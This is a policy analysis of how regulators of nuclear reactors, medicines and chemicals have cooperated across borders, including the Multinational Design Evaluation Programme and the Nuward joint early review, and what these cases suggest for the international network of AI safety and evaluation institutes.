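# Lessons from cross-border regulatory harmonization for networks of AI safety institutes

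## Kinds of cooperation between regulators, and the AI safety institutes

Many products need a government's approval before anyone may sell or operate them, and that approval usually applies only in the country that granted it. A company selling the same aircraft, medicine or nuclear reactor in ten countries may therefore need ten reviews. Governments have tried for decades to avoid this duplication. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, calls the field international regulatory co-operation. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* defines it as any formal or informal arrangement between countries to work together on designing, monitoring or enforcing rules.

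Governments now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. Several have set up bodies to test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer releases much the same model in many countries, and governments have not settled whether each of them should test it from scratch.

The OECD divides the costs that differing national rules impose on traders into three kinds: finding out what each country requires, adapting production to it, and proving to each administration that the product conforms. Duplicated review falls under the third. It also takes up the time of regulators' scarce experts. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's document on reliance (IMDRF (2026)) describes the resources of regulators, industry and certifying bodies as increasingly constrained while health technologies grow more complex.

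A second review gives regulators another chance to catch a mistake. Suppose each review misses a given fault one time in ten. If three regulators work independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Real reviews are less independent than that, because the regulators read the same company's documents and often use the same tests, so the true figure is between one in ten and one in a thousand. Finding the fault in country B also protects people in country A only if B tells A about it.

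### Six forms of cooperation

The forms of cooperation below are ordered roughly by how much authority a country gives up, from least to most. Another OECD report instead lists 11 categories of cooperation, and APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, describes a New Zealand scheme that runs from unilateral action through informal cooperation to full harmonization. Harmonization means making the rules, requirements or methods of several countries more alike. Harmonization alone doesn't remove any reviews, but most of the forms below require some harmonization.

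In a hypothetical example, a company wants to sell a wearable insulin pump in countries A, B and C. A full review takes 1,000 hours of expert time in each country: 600 to test the pump, 300 to study the results and the design, and 100 to weigh the risks and decide. Without cooperation, the three countries spend 3,000 hours in total.

Under information exchange, regulators share their findings, but each still does its own full review. When A's laboratory finds that the low-battery alarm sometimes fails in the cold, it tells the regulators in B and C, who then know to check for the fault. This saves no time, but it improves the reviews in B and C.

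In a joint review, several regulators examine the same product together or divide the work, but each decides for itself, so one may refuse a product that another approves. For a medical pump, regulator A might test the battery and the alarm, regulator B the dosing, and regulator C the software, so that each test is done only once. If all three attend every test, they save little work but have more people looking for problems.

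Under reliance, A reviews the pump without B taking part, and B uses A's assessment as part of the basis for its own decision, with no duty to follow it. The World Health Organization has promoted this for medicines and vaccines. In its *Good reliance practices and examples* (2020), the relying authority may give "significant weight" to another's assessment but remains independent, responsible and accountable for its decisions. B might spend 200 hours on A's report and on issues specific to B, such as a hotter climate, and then 100 hours on the decision. If B stops trusting A, it can go back to a full review the next day.

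Acceptance of test data obliges B to accept results produced abroad under agreed methods, but B still draws its own conclusion from them. It can no longer order a repeat of the alarm test just because it prefers its own laboratory, but it can look at the same figures as A and reject the pump. The best-known scheme covers the safety testing of chemicals, and the OECD credits it with saving more than 309 million euros a year.

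Mutual recognition goes further than reliance. Two or more countries agree to treat one another's inspections, certificates or approvals as equivalent to their own, so a product certified in one can be sold in the others. Under the WHO definitions quoted in *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition*, a relying regulator "may" take another's work into account, while recognition is routine. Each country therefore has to check the other's regulator in advance, instead of checking its products. An agreement can also be limited to, for example, factory inspections and leave out approvals. The cases in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD study, include the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU.

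Finally, countries can hand the decision to one body whose approval binds them all, as in the EU's centralized authorization of medicines. B may have experts on the committee, but it makes no separate decision.

On these made-up figures, the totals for the pump come out as follows.

| Form | Hours of review in three countries | Can B refuse the pump? |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 | Yes |
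| Information exchange | 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 | Yes |
| Joint review, testing divided | 600 + 3 × 400 = 1,800 | Yes |
| Reliance on A's review | 1,000 + 2 × 300 = 1,600 | Yes |
| Acceptance of test data | 600 + 3 × 400 = 1,800 | Yes, but it cannot demand a repeat of the tests |
| Mutual recognition of approvals | 1,000 | Only under an exception in the agreement |
| Single binding approval | 1,000 | No |

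Reliance saves more hours here than acceptance of test data, even though only the latter is binding, so the hours do not fall steadily as countries give up authority. The duty to accept test data does let the pump's maker plan on testing once, whereas under reliance B may change its mind. The two forms that take the fewest hours also leave only one full review, so if that review misses the fault, as one in ten does, the fault goes through in all three countries.

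The hours don't reflect the downsides of cooperation. The OECD lists the resources needed to build and maintain it, rules that fit a country less well than its own would, bottlenecks in implementation, and a loss of sovereignty, "real or perceived".

### Methods, results and judgements

Regulators who cooperate on the pump can share a test method, a test result or a judgement about acceptable risk. The method is to cool fifty pumps to five degrees, run the batteries down and count how many alarms sound within thirty seconds. The result is that count, say 48 out of 50, and the judgement is whether it is good enough.

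The alarm procedure, the result and the judgement differ greatly in how hard they are to share. A can publish the procedure because it contains nothing about any particular company. The result concerns one company's product and may be in a file with trade secrets, so A needs the company's consent or a law that allows disclosure. The judgement depends on the country. A regulator may well reject a pump whose alarm fails twice in fifty if patients already have three good pumps, but accepting it may be right if they would otherwise have none. Two regulators can therefore agree on the procedure and the result but decide differently without either making an error.

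When countries accept each other's test data, they share methods and results but still make their own judgements. Mutual recognition of approvals goes further, because each country also accepts the others' judgements, and a single binding approval replaces separate national judgements altogether. The OECD considers cooperation a necessary part of successful policy in fields that rest on science and benefit from shared methods, and gives chemical testing as its example. AI testing is a much younger science than chemical testing, and its methods are still in dispute.

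### The AI safety institutes and their Network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops ways to test them. Many no longer use that name. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in 2025. By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

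The institutes are very unequal. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, which matters for cooperation because partners need to read an assessment before they can rely on it.

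The institutes have had a common forum since November 2024, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) names CAISI as the forum's founder. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new name without the word "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change of name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

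Members describe the network's purpose differently. The UK government speaks of public trust and the adoption of AI, while NIST says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with such different aims can still agree on how to run a test, but they seem less likely to agree on how much risk to accept. The narrower focus on measurement lets them avoid that question.

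The Network is a technical forum and has no power to approve, refuse or delay a model. Each country's law determines what its institute can demand of a developer. So far the Network has mostly produced work on methods, although members have also tested models together. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which members agreed, and in July, when members met in Seoul, it completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance as support for third-party evaluators. In the terms used above, the Network's work is harmonization plus some information exchange.

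Pairs of members are at about the same stage. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods. Sensitive reporting will go through the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The two countries will also "explore" coordinated evaluations, but neither has promised to use the other's findings in place of its own.

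*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, the UK, France and Japan did not sign. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's milder *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the Network a possible role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable but leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities". The UK, France and Japan signed this declaration, but the United States did not. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada signed both texts. So there is fairly wide support for sharing methods and results, but much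 less for sharing judgements.

### What a model evaluation is

In a model evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of tasks under recorded conditions, scores its output, and draws a conclusion about what it can do or tends to do. For example, an institute might want to know whether a model could help a criminal break into computer systems. It first writes down that objective. Then it chooses or builds a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This benchmark might contain a hundred small programs, each with a security flaw that the model must find and exploit. The institute runs the model on the tasks, checks the transcripts for problems, such as a broken tool that made a task impossible, and reports a score with its uncertainty.

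Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can perform better when the tester prompts it more skilfully. Given a bare instruction, a model might solve 40 of a hundred tasks; given software tools, better instructions and several attempts, it might solve 65. Prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do is called elicitation. Neither score is wrong. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement among Network members that an evaluation may measure either best-case performance or performance in expected use, depending on its objective. For judging what determined criminals could do with the model, 65 is the more relevant number, but it is only a lower bound, since someone more skilled may get 80.

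Scores also vary by chance. With a hundred tasks and a score near 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If two institutes separately draw a hundred tasks from the same large pool and report 40% and 48%, the difference could easily be due to chance. If one of them also allowed the model more attempts, the difference can't be interpreted. The Network's guidance focuses heavily on settings, scoring and elicitation because one institute's result is of limited use to another until they agree on these.

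Methods are also harder to share here than they were for the pump. In a paper that AISI summarizes, Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methodology, but would withhold sensitive details such as test questions about biological weapons and techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Published details could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data, in which case a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. The signatories in Paris similarly limited their promise to publishing the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations.

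### Three questions for every scheme

Regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines, chemicals and security products have between them tried most of these forms of cooperation. Their experience is the best available evidence of what the institutes could expect.

The legal basis for cooperation between regulators can be a treaty, a national statute or a memorandum between two agencies. These differ in whether a regulator may withdraw and whether it may lawfully act on another body's work.

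Regulators may be able to share only their methods, their methods and results, or the whole confidential file. What they can share often depends on the company's consent.

The hardest question to answer is how much duplicated review the scheme removed. The OECD calls the chemicals scheme "a rare case" in which anyone has quantified the benefits and costs of such cooperation. For most of the others, the evidence is a count of joint reports or recognized certificates, and recognizing a certificate saves work only if the regulator would otherwise have done the review itself.

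## Reactor designs: the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme

Before anyone may build a nuclear power station, a national regulator must accept that the reactor design is safe. The company describes each safety system, calculates what would happen if a pipe broke or the power failed, and gives the regulator the calculations to check. Repeating the process in another country is expensive. The French company Areva was already building its EPR reactor in Finland and France when it applied for approval in the United States. Modifying the design and preparing the 12,000 pages of paperwork cost $200 million and took about 325 engineers, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva puts USEPR before regulators*.

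Regulators started the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) in 2006 to share some of this work. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs its secretariat. The programme had sixteen member regulators in 2017 and has six now.

### From approval to evaluation

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish regulators were already cooperating on the EPR. Nils Diaz, who then chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wanted to build a larger programme on this cooperation. In *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1*, Diaz (2005) pointed out that the French, German and Finnish regulators had been reviewing the EPR for several years and could help the NRC with its review. He asked for two extra staff for the first year and thought net savings were likely in later years.

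Diaz's longer-term plan, described in *Multinational Design Approval Program for New Nuclear Power Plants* (2005), went much further and had three stages. First, foreign experts would help with American reviews. Countries would then converge on engineering codes and quality requirements, and accept one another's oversight of component factories. In the last stage, approved designs would have "multinational acceptance" in all participating countries. National regulators would still decide on sites, construction and operation, and would keep their legal authority. The plan therefore lay between reliance and mutual recognition. Diaz did not say what would happen if a country disliked a design that the others had accepted.

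The Commission approved only the first stage. Under the conditions in *COMNJD-05-0006* (Vietti-Cook, 2005), the NRC would make its arrangements under existing bilateral agreements, foreign regulators would act as expert consultants, and NRC staff would evaluate any foreign advice in detail before using it.

In a letter to the French regulator, NRC (2007) described how this worked. The Finnish regulator sent its applicant's documents on the design of the EPR's main control room. NRC staff studied them and sent back questions, and the Finns were expected to do the same once an American application arrived. The regulators exchanged information, but each remained solely responsible for its own review.

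In *Multinational Design Evaluation Program (MDEP) Stage 2 Conclusions and Recommendations*, NRC commissioner Jaczko (2007) objected to the programme's direction, arguing that American nuclear rules were a sovereign responsibility and should not depend on other countries' practices. He expected problems with liability, information protection and intellectual property. He also worried that governments new to nuclear power might use a ready-made approval to "short-circuit the hard work" of building a strong safety agency. The other two commissioners, Dale Klein and Peter Lyons, rejected his proposal. Lyons answered that regulators should learn from one another's experience and need not each start from nothing. Jaczko's worry about newcomers applies to any scheme in which regulators rely on each other's assessments, since a regulator that always borrows them may never learn to judge their quality.

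In a year-long pilot project, the participating regulators then compared their requirements for severe accidents, emergency cooling and digital control systems. Reyes (2007) reported in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program* that the steering committee concluded from the pilot that harmonizing requirements was not feasible in the short term, meaning for the designs then under review. The committee proposed merging the three stages into one programme of cooperation, which might lead to similar practices and eventually similar requirements. The new plan did not include multinational approval, and "Evaluation" had already replaced "Approval" in the programme's name.

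### Working groups and common positions

The regulators run MDEP under terms of reference they agreed among themselves, not under a treaty, and each keeps full authority over its own licences. In the first phase, from 2006 to 2021, a policy group set the direction and a steering technical committee supervised two kinds of working group. Some groups each dealt with a single reactor design and brought together regulators that were reviewing it or expected to. Others each dealt with an issue that arises in any reactor, such as digital control systems, the codes for pressure vessels and pipes, or the inspection of suppliers.

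The programme began with ten regulators, from Canada, China, Finland, France, Japan, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, the United Arab Emirates, Sweden, Türkiye, Hungary and Argentina joined between 2012 and 2017. By 2018 it had covered six designs.

MDEP's main product is the common position, a published statement of what several regulators jointly find acceptable on one technical question. Its *Phase 1 Summary Report* lists 39 common positions, 19 of which concern a particular design.

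| Reactor design | Regulators that took part, at least for a time | Common positions on the design |
|---|---|---|
| EPR | Canada, China, Finland, France, India, Sweden, UK, US | 7 |
| AP1000 | Canada, China, India, Sweden, UK, US | 3 |
| APR1400 | Finland, South Korea, UAE, US | 4 |
| ABWR | Finland, Japan, Sweden, UK, US | 1 |
| VVER | China, Finland, Hungary, India, Russia, Türkiye | 3 |
| HPR1000 | Argentina, China, South Africa, UK | 1 |

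The other 20 apply to reactors generally, and 13 of those are about digital control. Seven of the 39 deal with lessons from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, one for each design and one for all the designs. MDEP also produced 43 technical reports, which mostly compare national requirements and practices.

No regulator has to follow a common position, and one that wants to adopt it must do so through its country's normal procedures. The number of documents is therefore a poor guide to their effect. One useful common position concerned the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. After an accident, the AP1000 relies on steam condensing inside the containment building and running back into a large water tank, from which it can cool the reactor again. Regulators found problems with the calculations of how much water would return. Westinghouse did further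 work, and the regulators with active reviews reached a common position on it because the problem affected the AP1000s proposed for each country. The countries involved all benefited from this single technical discussion.

The position on fuel for the South Korean APR1400 was more detailed. Radiation may, over the years, weaken the metal grids that hold the fuel rods apart, which matters in an earthquake. The regulators of South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States approved the same way of showing that the grids would hold: a series of tests on grids and fuel assemblies, followed by a new analysis of how the fuel would respond. A company that knows this in advance can do the work once for all three regulators.

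### Testing only the first plant

Some tests of a new reactor check the design more than the individual plant. For example, engineers may attach instruments to the parts inside the reactor vessel to measure how much those parts vibrate. If the first plant passes, repeating the test on a second plant of the same design will probably add little. Engineers call this a first-plant-only test.

A regulator has to decide whether to accept a test done at another plant, possibly in another country and under another regulator's supervision. The April 2018 version of MDEP's common position on these tests gives guidance to companies that want credit for a test done on the first unit of a similar type, including preconditions they have to meet. The AP1000 has some tests for the first plant only and others for the first three plants. MDEP's *AP1000 Working Group Closure Report* (2021) describes how the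 group applied each precondition to claims for credit at later reactors.

Taishan 1 in China was the first EPR to run the vibration test. Experts from MDEP's commissioning group observed the measurements there, so they had less need to take the result on trust. Afterwards they wrote down the practical arrangements that others should make before observing such a test.

Letting one plant rely on a test already done at another comes closer to removing duplicated work outright than anything else MDEP did. The arrangement resembles chemicals regulators' acceptance of each other's test data, except that nuclear regulators have no duty to accept. It probably saves the plant's owner more work than it saves the regulator, since someone still has to check the preconditions. The case for skipping the test also depends on the two plants being alike, and it is weaker if a country has required changes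 to the part under test.

### Inspecting a supplier together

A factory that makes pumps or valves for reactors in several countries may receive inspectors from each country. MDEP tried to make better use of these visits through multinational inspections, in which one regulator inspected the factory under its own rules while others took an active part. Each participant could then use the findings relevant to its own regulations.

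This arrangement let regulators start before they had agreed on common rules. If regulator A checks a factory's welding records and regulator B has the same welding requirement, B can use the finding. If B also requires training for welders, it checks that separately. The regulators later agreed on common quality criteria for such inspections, a protocol for organizing them, and guidance on counterfeit parts.

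The scale was modest. Mourlon and Holahan (2014), in a presentation at MDEP's third conference, counted twelve witnessed inspections, in which foreign regulators observed, and one joint inspection. Observing another country's inspectors is a good way to find out how careful they are, but it doesn't necessarily spare the visitor an inspection of its own. Reyes had planned for the NRC to take part only in inspections that it was going to carry out anyway. He expected the presence of other regulators, particularly the one from the factory's own country, to make these inspections more efficient and better. The group later also began to share the results of members' national inspection programmes, which probably saves more work per hour spent because nobody has to travel.

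### Digital control systems

Modern reactors use software both to run the plant and to shut it down in an emergency. Engineers protect against equipment failure by installing several copies of a device, so that another takes over if one breaks. This may not help with software, because each copy contains the same mistakes. A regulator has to ask whether a single bug could disable all the copies at once, and whether a fault in the ordinary control system could spread to the safety system.

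The EPR's regulators set up an expert subgroup on digital control at their first working group meeting, in January 2008. The subgroup produced a common position recording where the regulators agreed on the design of the EPR's control system. A separate working group dealt with digital control in all reactors and published 13 common positions over ten years. The position on software failures directs readers to include such failures in the plant's safety analysis, and describes diversity, such as using two systems built in different ways, as effective in limiting the damage. Other positions cover keeping communication between systems from undermining their independence, testing before and after installation, and keeping designs simple, since faults are harder to find in complicated ones.

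This group produced more common positions than any other MDEP group because its positions describe methods and kinds of evidence. Regulators could write and publish them without revealing any company's secrets, and didn't need to be reviewing the same reactor at the same time. The AP1000 group had its own digital subgroup, but it met only occasionally, and members closed it in 2019 because they had no design-specific work for it and the general group was active.

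### Ten reviews of three designs

Between 2009 and 2021, the American, British and Chinese regulators each completed a safety assessment of the AP1000 and found the design acceptable under its own regulations. The Chinese, Finnish, French and British regulators each published an evaluation of the EPR, and the South Korean, Emirati and American regulators each evaluated the APR1400. The regulators exchanged questions, draft findings and calculations, but each produced its own evaluation, so the three designs received ten evaluations in total.

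Differences in national rules were a large part of the reason. In the AP1000 group, one country's regulations let companies choose how to meet a requirement, while another's prescribed a specific method. Members dealt with this by patiently explaining their rules to one another, but MDEP reports that in many cases such a difference could lead to changes in the design from country to country. Where that happened, regulators were reviewing slightly different reactors.

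The ABWR, a boiling water reactor, had diverged even more. Its working group compared eight existing and proposed versions and found seven noteworthy differences in the features for handling severe accidents. The group wrote a separate report on the regulatory reasons for those differences.

Regulators could also compare how different countries had assessed the EPR. MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021) describes a comparison of probabilistic safety assessments, which estimate how likely various combinations of failures are to cause an accident. The comparison covered Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, Flamanville 3 in France, and the British and American versions, with some systems of Taishan 1 added later. Part of the variation between the assessments came from real differences in design and operation. The rest came from differences in modelling assumptions, component failure rate data,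 and how far each project had progressed.

A second comparison covered the amount of radioactive material that each country assumed was in the reactor's cooling water. The discrepancies arose from historical practices, the experience available and the methods used, and had little to do with the EPR itself. Two regulators can therefore calculate different risks for the same equipment, much as two AI safety institutes can get different scores from one model if they set up the test differently. Regulators need to compare their assumptions to tell whether they disagree about the reactor itself or about how to calculate its risks.

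MDEP eventually gave up on uniformity as an aim. It concluded that gradual harmonization in specific areas was useful and achievable, but that the goal should not be to make all requirements identical or to write a single code for all countries. Julien Collet, who chaired the steering technical committee from 2015 to 2021, went a little further in *MDEP Key Achievements and Lessons Learnt* (2023), where he called harmonizing requirements "not always achievable or desirable".

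### Timing and competing work

Joint work also depended on several countries reviewing a design at about the same time, and they rarely did. One member of the AP1000 group was only beginning to prepare its safety review when the others were ready to finish. A regulator that starts late can benefit from reading the others' work but has little to offer in return. The EPR group had the same difficulty. Some subjects were not of current interest to every member, and regulators could say less about an assessment while they were conducting it.

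Commercial events disrupted the groups too. When Westinghouse went bankrupt, several countries dropped or slowed their plans for AP1000s, and only two countries attended many of the AP1000 group's later meetings. Finland left the APR1400 and ABWR groups after its Olkiluoto 4 project was cancelled in 2015. Because its review of the EPR had been suspended, the NRC stopped taking part in that design's group in 2016, four years after Canada had finished its own review and left. When a regulator leaves, the group loses its experience unless someone has written it down. The institutes are less exposed to this problem because a frontier model usually reaches many countries within a short time, but that also leaves them much less time to organize.

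MDEP found that "other regulatory work of higher priority" most often kept regulators from taking part, and that the COVID-19 pandemic made this worse. The experts a working group needs also have to finish the national review. National law sets deadlines and duties for that review, while MDEP imposed none of comparable force. Collet likewise concluded that coordinating decisions takes a lot of time and resources, and that the approach works when participants have similar expectations, levels of involvement and project schedules.

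### The library and its limits

MDEP set up a password-protected electronic library, managed by the NEA, for exchanging documents. All member regulators can open the general part, but only those in the relevant working group can open the restricted areas. The information is generally for the participating regulators' use alone, and recipients must protect anything the originator considers proprietary or sensitive.

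MDEP also agreed on how to handle requests for documents from countries outside the programme. The NEA can release non-proprietary documents at its own discretion. For proprietary ones, it must either get permission from the country that supplied them or refer the requester to that country, so the supplier keeps control of these documents even after they enter a shared archive.

The regulators gained a good deal from working together. A company operating an EPR could not tell its own regulator about foreign EPR projects, but the regulators could learn about all the projects by talking to one another directly. They saw one another's review findings early and shared independent calculations they had commissioned to check the companies' claims. They also visited construction sites together and questioned foreign operators.

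But detailed design information remained hard to share. Some of it was proprietary or confidential in every country in the EPR group, and MDEP admits that the group reached its information-sharing goal "only partially". The risk assessment experts could use the library for only part of their material, so they invited the reactor's vendor and the licence applicants to meetings and asked them for the details. With the companies' approval, members could then use some of the data.

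MDEP considered companies crucial for resolving specific issues but warned that having them in the room could stifle discussion between regulators. Vendors worried that so many members could open the library, and MDEP had to make clear to them that only participating regulators had access. Jaczko had been right to expect trouble over protecting information. Reyes's 2007 paper had listed a legal framework for free exchange among the things to develop, but fourteen years later members were still sharing information under different terms. They also had to take account of export licences and commercial interests. Even within the AP1000 group, members asked to keep a compilation of questions and answers between the American and Chinese regulators to themselves, although some of the documents in it were already public.

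### Savings that nobody measured

In 2005 Diaz expected net savings, and in 2007 Reyes expected efficiency gains. The *Phase 1 Summary Report* counts documents, members and conference participants but does not estimate the hours or money saved. It states that common positions have made it possible to avoid additional assessment work. The EPR group reported, also without figures, that regulators could "take some credit" for one another's progress without repeating all the work.

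The NRC budgeted 2.7 full-time staff and $100,000 for MDEP in 2008, and requested 3.9 staff and the same sum for 2009. MDEP would have had to save the NRC almost four person-years of review in 2009 to break even on staff time. A saving of that size is plausible for an agency with several large reviews under way, but there is no evidence either way.

The clearer benefit was better reviews. MDEP reports that exchanges between regulators helped them discover safety issues and sometimes led them to widen the scope of a review. Following up a problem found abroad adds work, so MDEP may have succeeded even if it saved no time. This improvement would also be hard to measure, because nobody knows which problems each regulator would have found alone.

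### The smaller programme since 2021

In 2019 the policy group decided to end MDEP in its existing form because the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups were about to complete their planned work. All three closed in 2021. The inspection group moved to a broader NEA committee on nuclear regulation, as did the EPR members' remaining work on operating reactors. MDEP continued under a new management board, with working groups for the Russian VVER and the Chinese HPR1000.

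The regulators of Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Türkiye and the UK planned to take part. MDEP's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2021 to June 2023* (2026) records that Finland withdrew in June 2022 after its Hanhikivi 1 project was cancelled, and that the UK withdrew at the end of that year because its HPR1000 project had also been cancelled. The three regulators whose cooperation on the EPR led to MDEP are no longer members. Russia's regulator is still a member, although the NEA, which provides MDEP's secretariat, has suspended Russia's membership of the NEA.

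In the year covered by its most recent report, *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2024 to June 2025* (2026), MDEP started two new groups, one for high-temperature gas-cooled reactors and one for small and medium-sized light-water reactors on land. The VVER group held a workshop in Budapest for about 100 experts from regulators and industry. It also completed two technical reports, one on lessons from reviewing preliminary safety reports and one on removing heat from the containment after a severe accident. The group's four members, China, Hungary, Russia and Türkiye, all have VVERs under construction, so they have current problems to discuss.

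The HPR1000 group is in a weaker position. The report lists five of these reactors in operation and 17 under construction, all in China, while the group's other two members are Argentina and South Africa. In September 2024 the management board asked the group to review what it had achieved and consider what to do next.

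## Small reactors: joint reviews by a few regulators

MDEP did not resolve the reactor companies' main complaint, that a design accepted in one country still needed changes in the next. In *Viewpoint*, Claude Mayoral drew on years of work on EPRs in China, France, Finland and the UK to argue that earlier harmonization efforts, including MDEP, had "not gone far enough". Countries agreed on the goals of reactor safety but interpreted them differently. An industry group that Mayoral chairs collected examples of the resulting design changes and saw no discernible gain in safety from most of them, though regulators might well see more value in some.

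The complaint matters more for small modular reactors. These produce a few hundred megawatts at most, compared with about 1,650 for an EPR, and their developers hope to make them affordable by building many identical units. If each country requires its own version, much of that advantage disappears. Regulators also expected many applications for reactors with which they had little experience. International groups had discussed small reactors mostly in general terms, so three European regulators decided to study one design together before any of them had to license it.

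### Reviewing Nuward before its design was fixed

The design was Nuward, from the French company EDF. It originally had two 170-megawatt reactors in one building, each inside a steel containment vessel immersed in a pool of water. EDF claimed that the plant could cope with any accident covered by its basic design for at least three days without outside power or operator action.

| Period | Regulators | Topics |
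|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to June 2023 | Czechia, Finland, France | Safety objectives; accidents to plan for; passive cooling; computer codes; two reactors in one building; probabilistic safety assessment |
| November 2023 to December 2025 | The same three, plus the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden | Accidents beyond the basic design calculations; containment and radiation doses; preventing unintended chain reactions; electrical and control systems |
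| From early 2026 | The same six, plus Belgium and Italy | Failure of main components; safety classification of equipment; loss of outside power |

According to the *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review Pilot Phase Closure Report* (2023), the regulators chose topics that met at least one of four conditions: the topic affected the level of safety to expect, it was specific to small reactors and had little existing guidance, it would take a long time to assess, or a late change would be expensive. EDF also had to have the relevant documents ready.

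For each topic, EDF sent its documents at least a month before a technical meeting, and the regulators sent questions at least a week before it. About a month after the meeting, the regulators met without EDF. Each explained its country's rules and how well the design met them. They then wrote a joint summary of where they agreed and disagreed, which could include individual views, and answered EDF's comments on it.

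The review was voluntary and had no legal force. The regulators believed this made their discussions with EDF more open, since nobody was committing to a decision. It also meant each regulator would still have to do its own licensing review later.

The work took more effort than some of the regulators had expected. The Czech side used ten experts and the Finnish side six, plus a couple more to check the summaries. The French reported that the joint review took more staff than a purely national one would have. An early joint review is therefore worth the extra effort only if the later licensing reviews become shorter or the design needs fewer changes.

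### Different rules for the same reactor

The regulators found that they differed on spare equipment. If a plant needs two pumps to reach a stable state after an accident, an "N+1" rule requires a third in case one fails, and an "N+2" rule requires a fourth in case one fails while another is out for repair. Finland required N+2 for the relevant systems, while France and Czechia could accept N+1 with a good justification. Meeting the Finnish rule could have required significant changes to Nuward, but the Finnish regulator was already rewriting its regulations and was seriously considering changing this one.

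The pilot report concluded that differing rules need not always lead to a different design, and this is one example. A country may also ask for more analysis of the same equipment. Dutch law, for example, requires a type of risk assessment that includes the harm an accident would do outside the plant. The other five countries in the second phase did not require this assessment. The company has to do another calculation, but the requirement doesn't by itself add any equipment.

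The second phase's closure report, *Nuward Joint Early Review* (2025), found that the six countries' laws were very similar and that most differences came from guidance or from how regulators interpreted it. All six wanted two devices for closing off certain pipes that pass through the containment, one inside and one outside, but they disagreed about whether a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction, counted as such a device.

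The regulators could not tell which of these disagreements would change the reactor, so they asked its designers at Nuward, by then a separate EDF subsidiary. Nuward found no contradictory requirements. Binding rules differed mostly because some countries were more cautious than others. In principle, a company can handle such differences by designing for the strictest country, but the pilot report had warned that satisfying every national practice with one design might sometimes be impossible, or might not improve safety overall.

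Some obstacles lay outside nuclear regulation. Labour law can affect the exit routes from the containment and so the number of hatches. Renaud Crassous, Nuward's chief executive at the time, mentioned fire regulations and the size of doors, which are hard to change once a plant is fully designed. He said in World Nuclear News' *More countries set to join Nuward SMR joint early review* that, because of such rules, a single design for every country was "still a dream".

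Nuward signed a non-disclosure agreement with each regulator, but the countries' transparency laws differed so much that each agreement had to be tailored. Even with these agreements, the group could not openly discuss protection against aircraft crashes, which can greatly affect the design, because much of the information was too sensitive. At EDF's request, the regulators also kept their detailed summaries of the pilot phase confidential, so other regulators can read the general lessons but cannot reuse the technical findings.

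Doubling the membership brought new views and more work. The three newcomers first had to go through the six topics from the pilot phase. With so many experts to bring together, the group held fewer meetings, did more of its work by email and moved its deadlines several times. It concluded that a forum with many members may have to lower its ambitions.

### A redesign halfway through

In July 2024, during the second phase, EDF announced that it would rework Nuward around proven technology because potential customers wanted more certainty about cost and schedule. The new version produces up to 400 megawatts and appears to have a single reactor. The regulators still finished their programme, though they had chosen its topics for the original design.

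Part of the regulators' work is still useful. According to the closure report, the review supported Nuward's decision to change course, and the company planned to consider the conclusions of both phases in the new version. What the regulators learned about one another's rules applies to any light-water reactor, but their views on particular features of the old plant, such as how two reactors in one building might affect each other, are probably much less useful. Reviewing a design early makes it easier to change, but also makes it more likely that the regulators will review something nobody builds. An AI safety institute that tests an unfinished model has the same problem if the developer keeps training it.

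By September 2026 the new design was complete. Hunt (2026) reported in *Nuward targets 10 SMRs in five EU countries* that the company wanted to start construction in 2030 and produce its first power in 2035. The eight regulators in the third phase expected to reach their conclusions by the end of 2026. Nobody can say how much work the early review saved until several of them have licensed the reactor.

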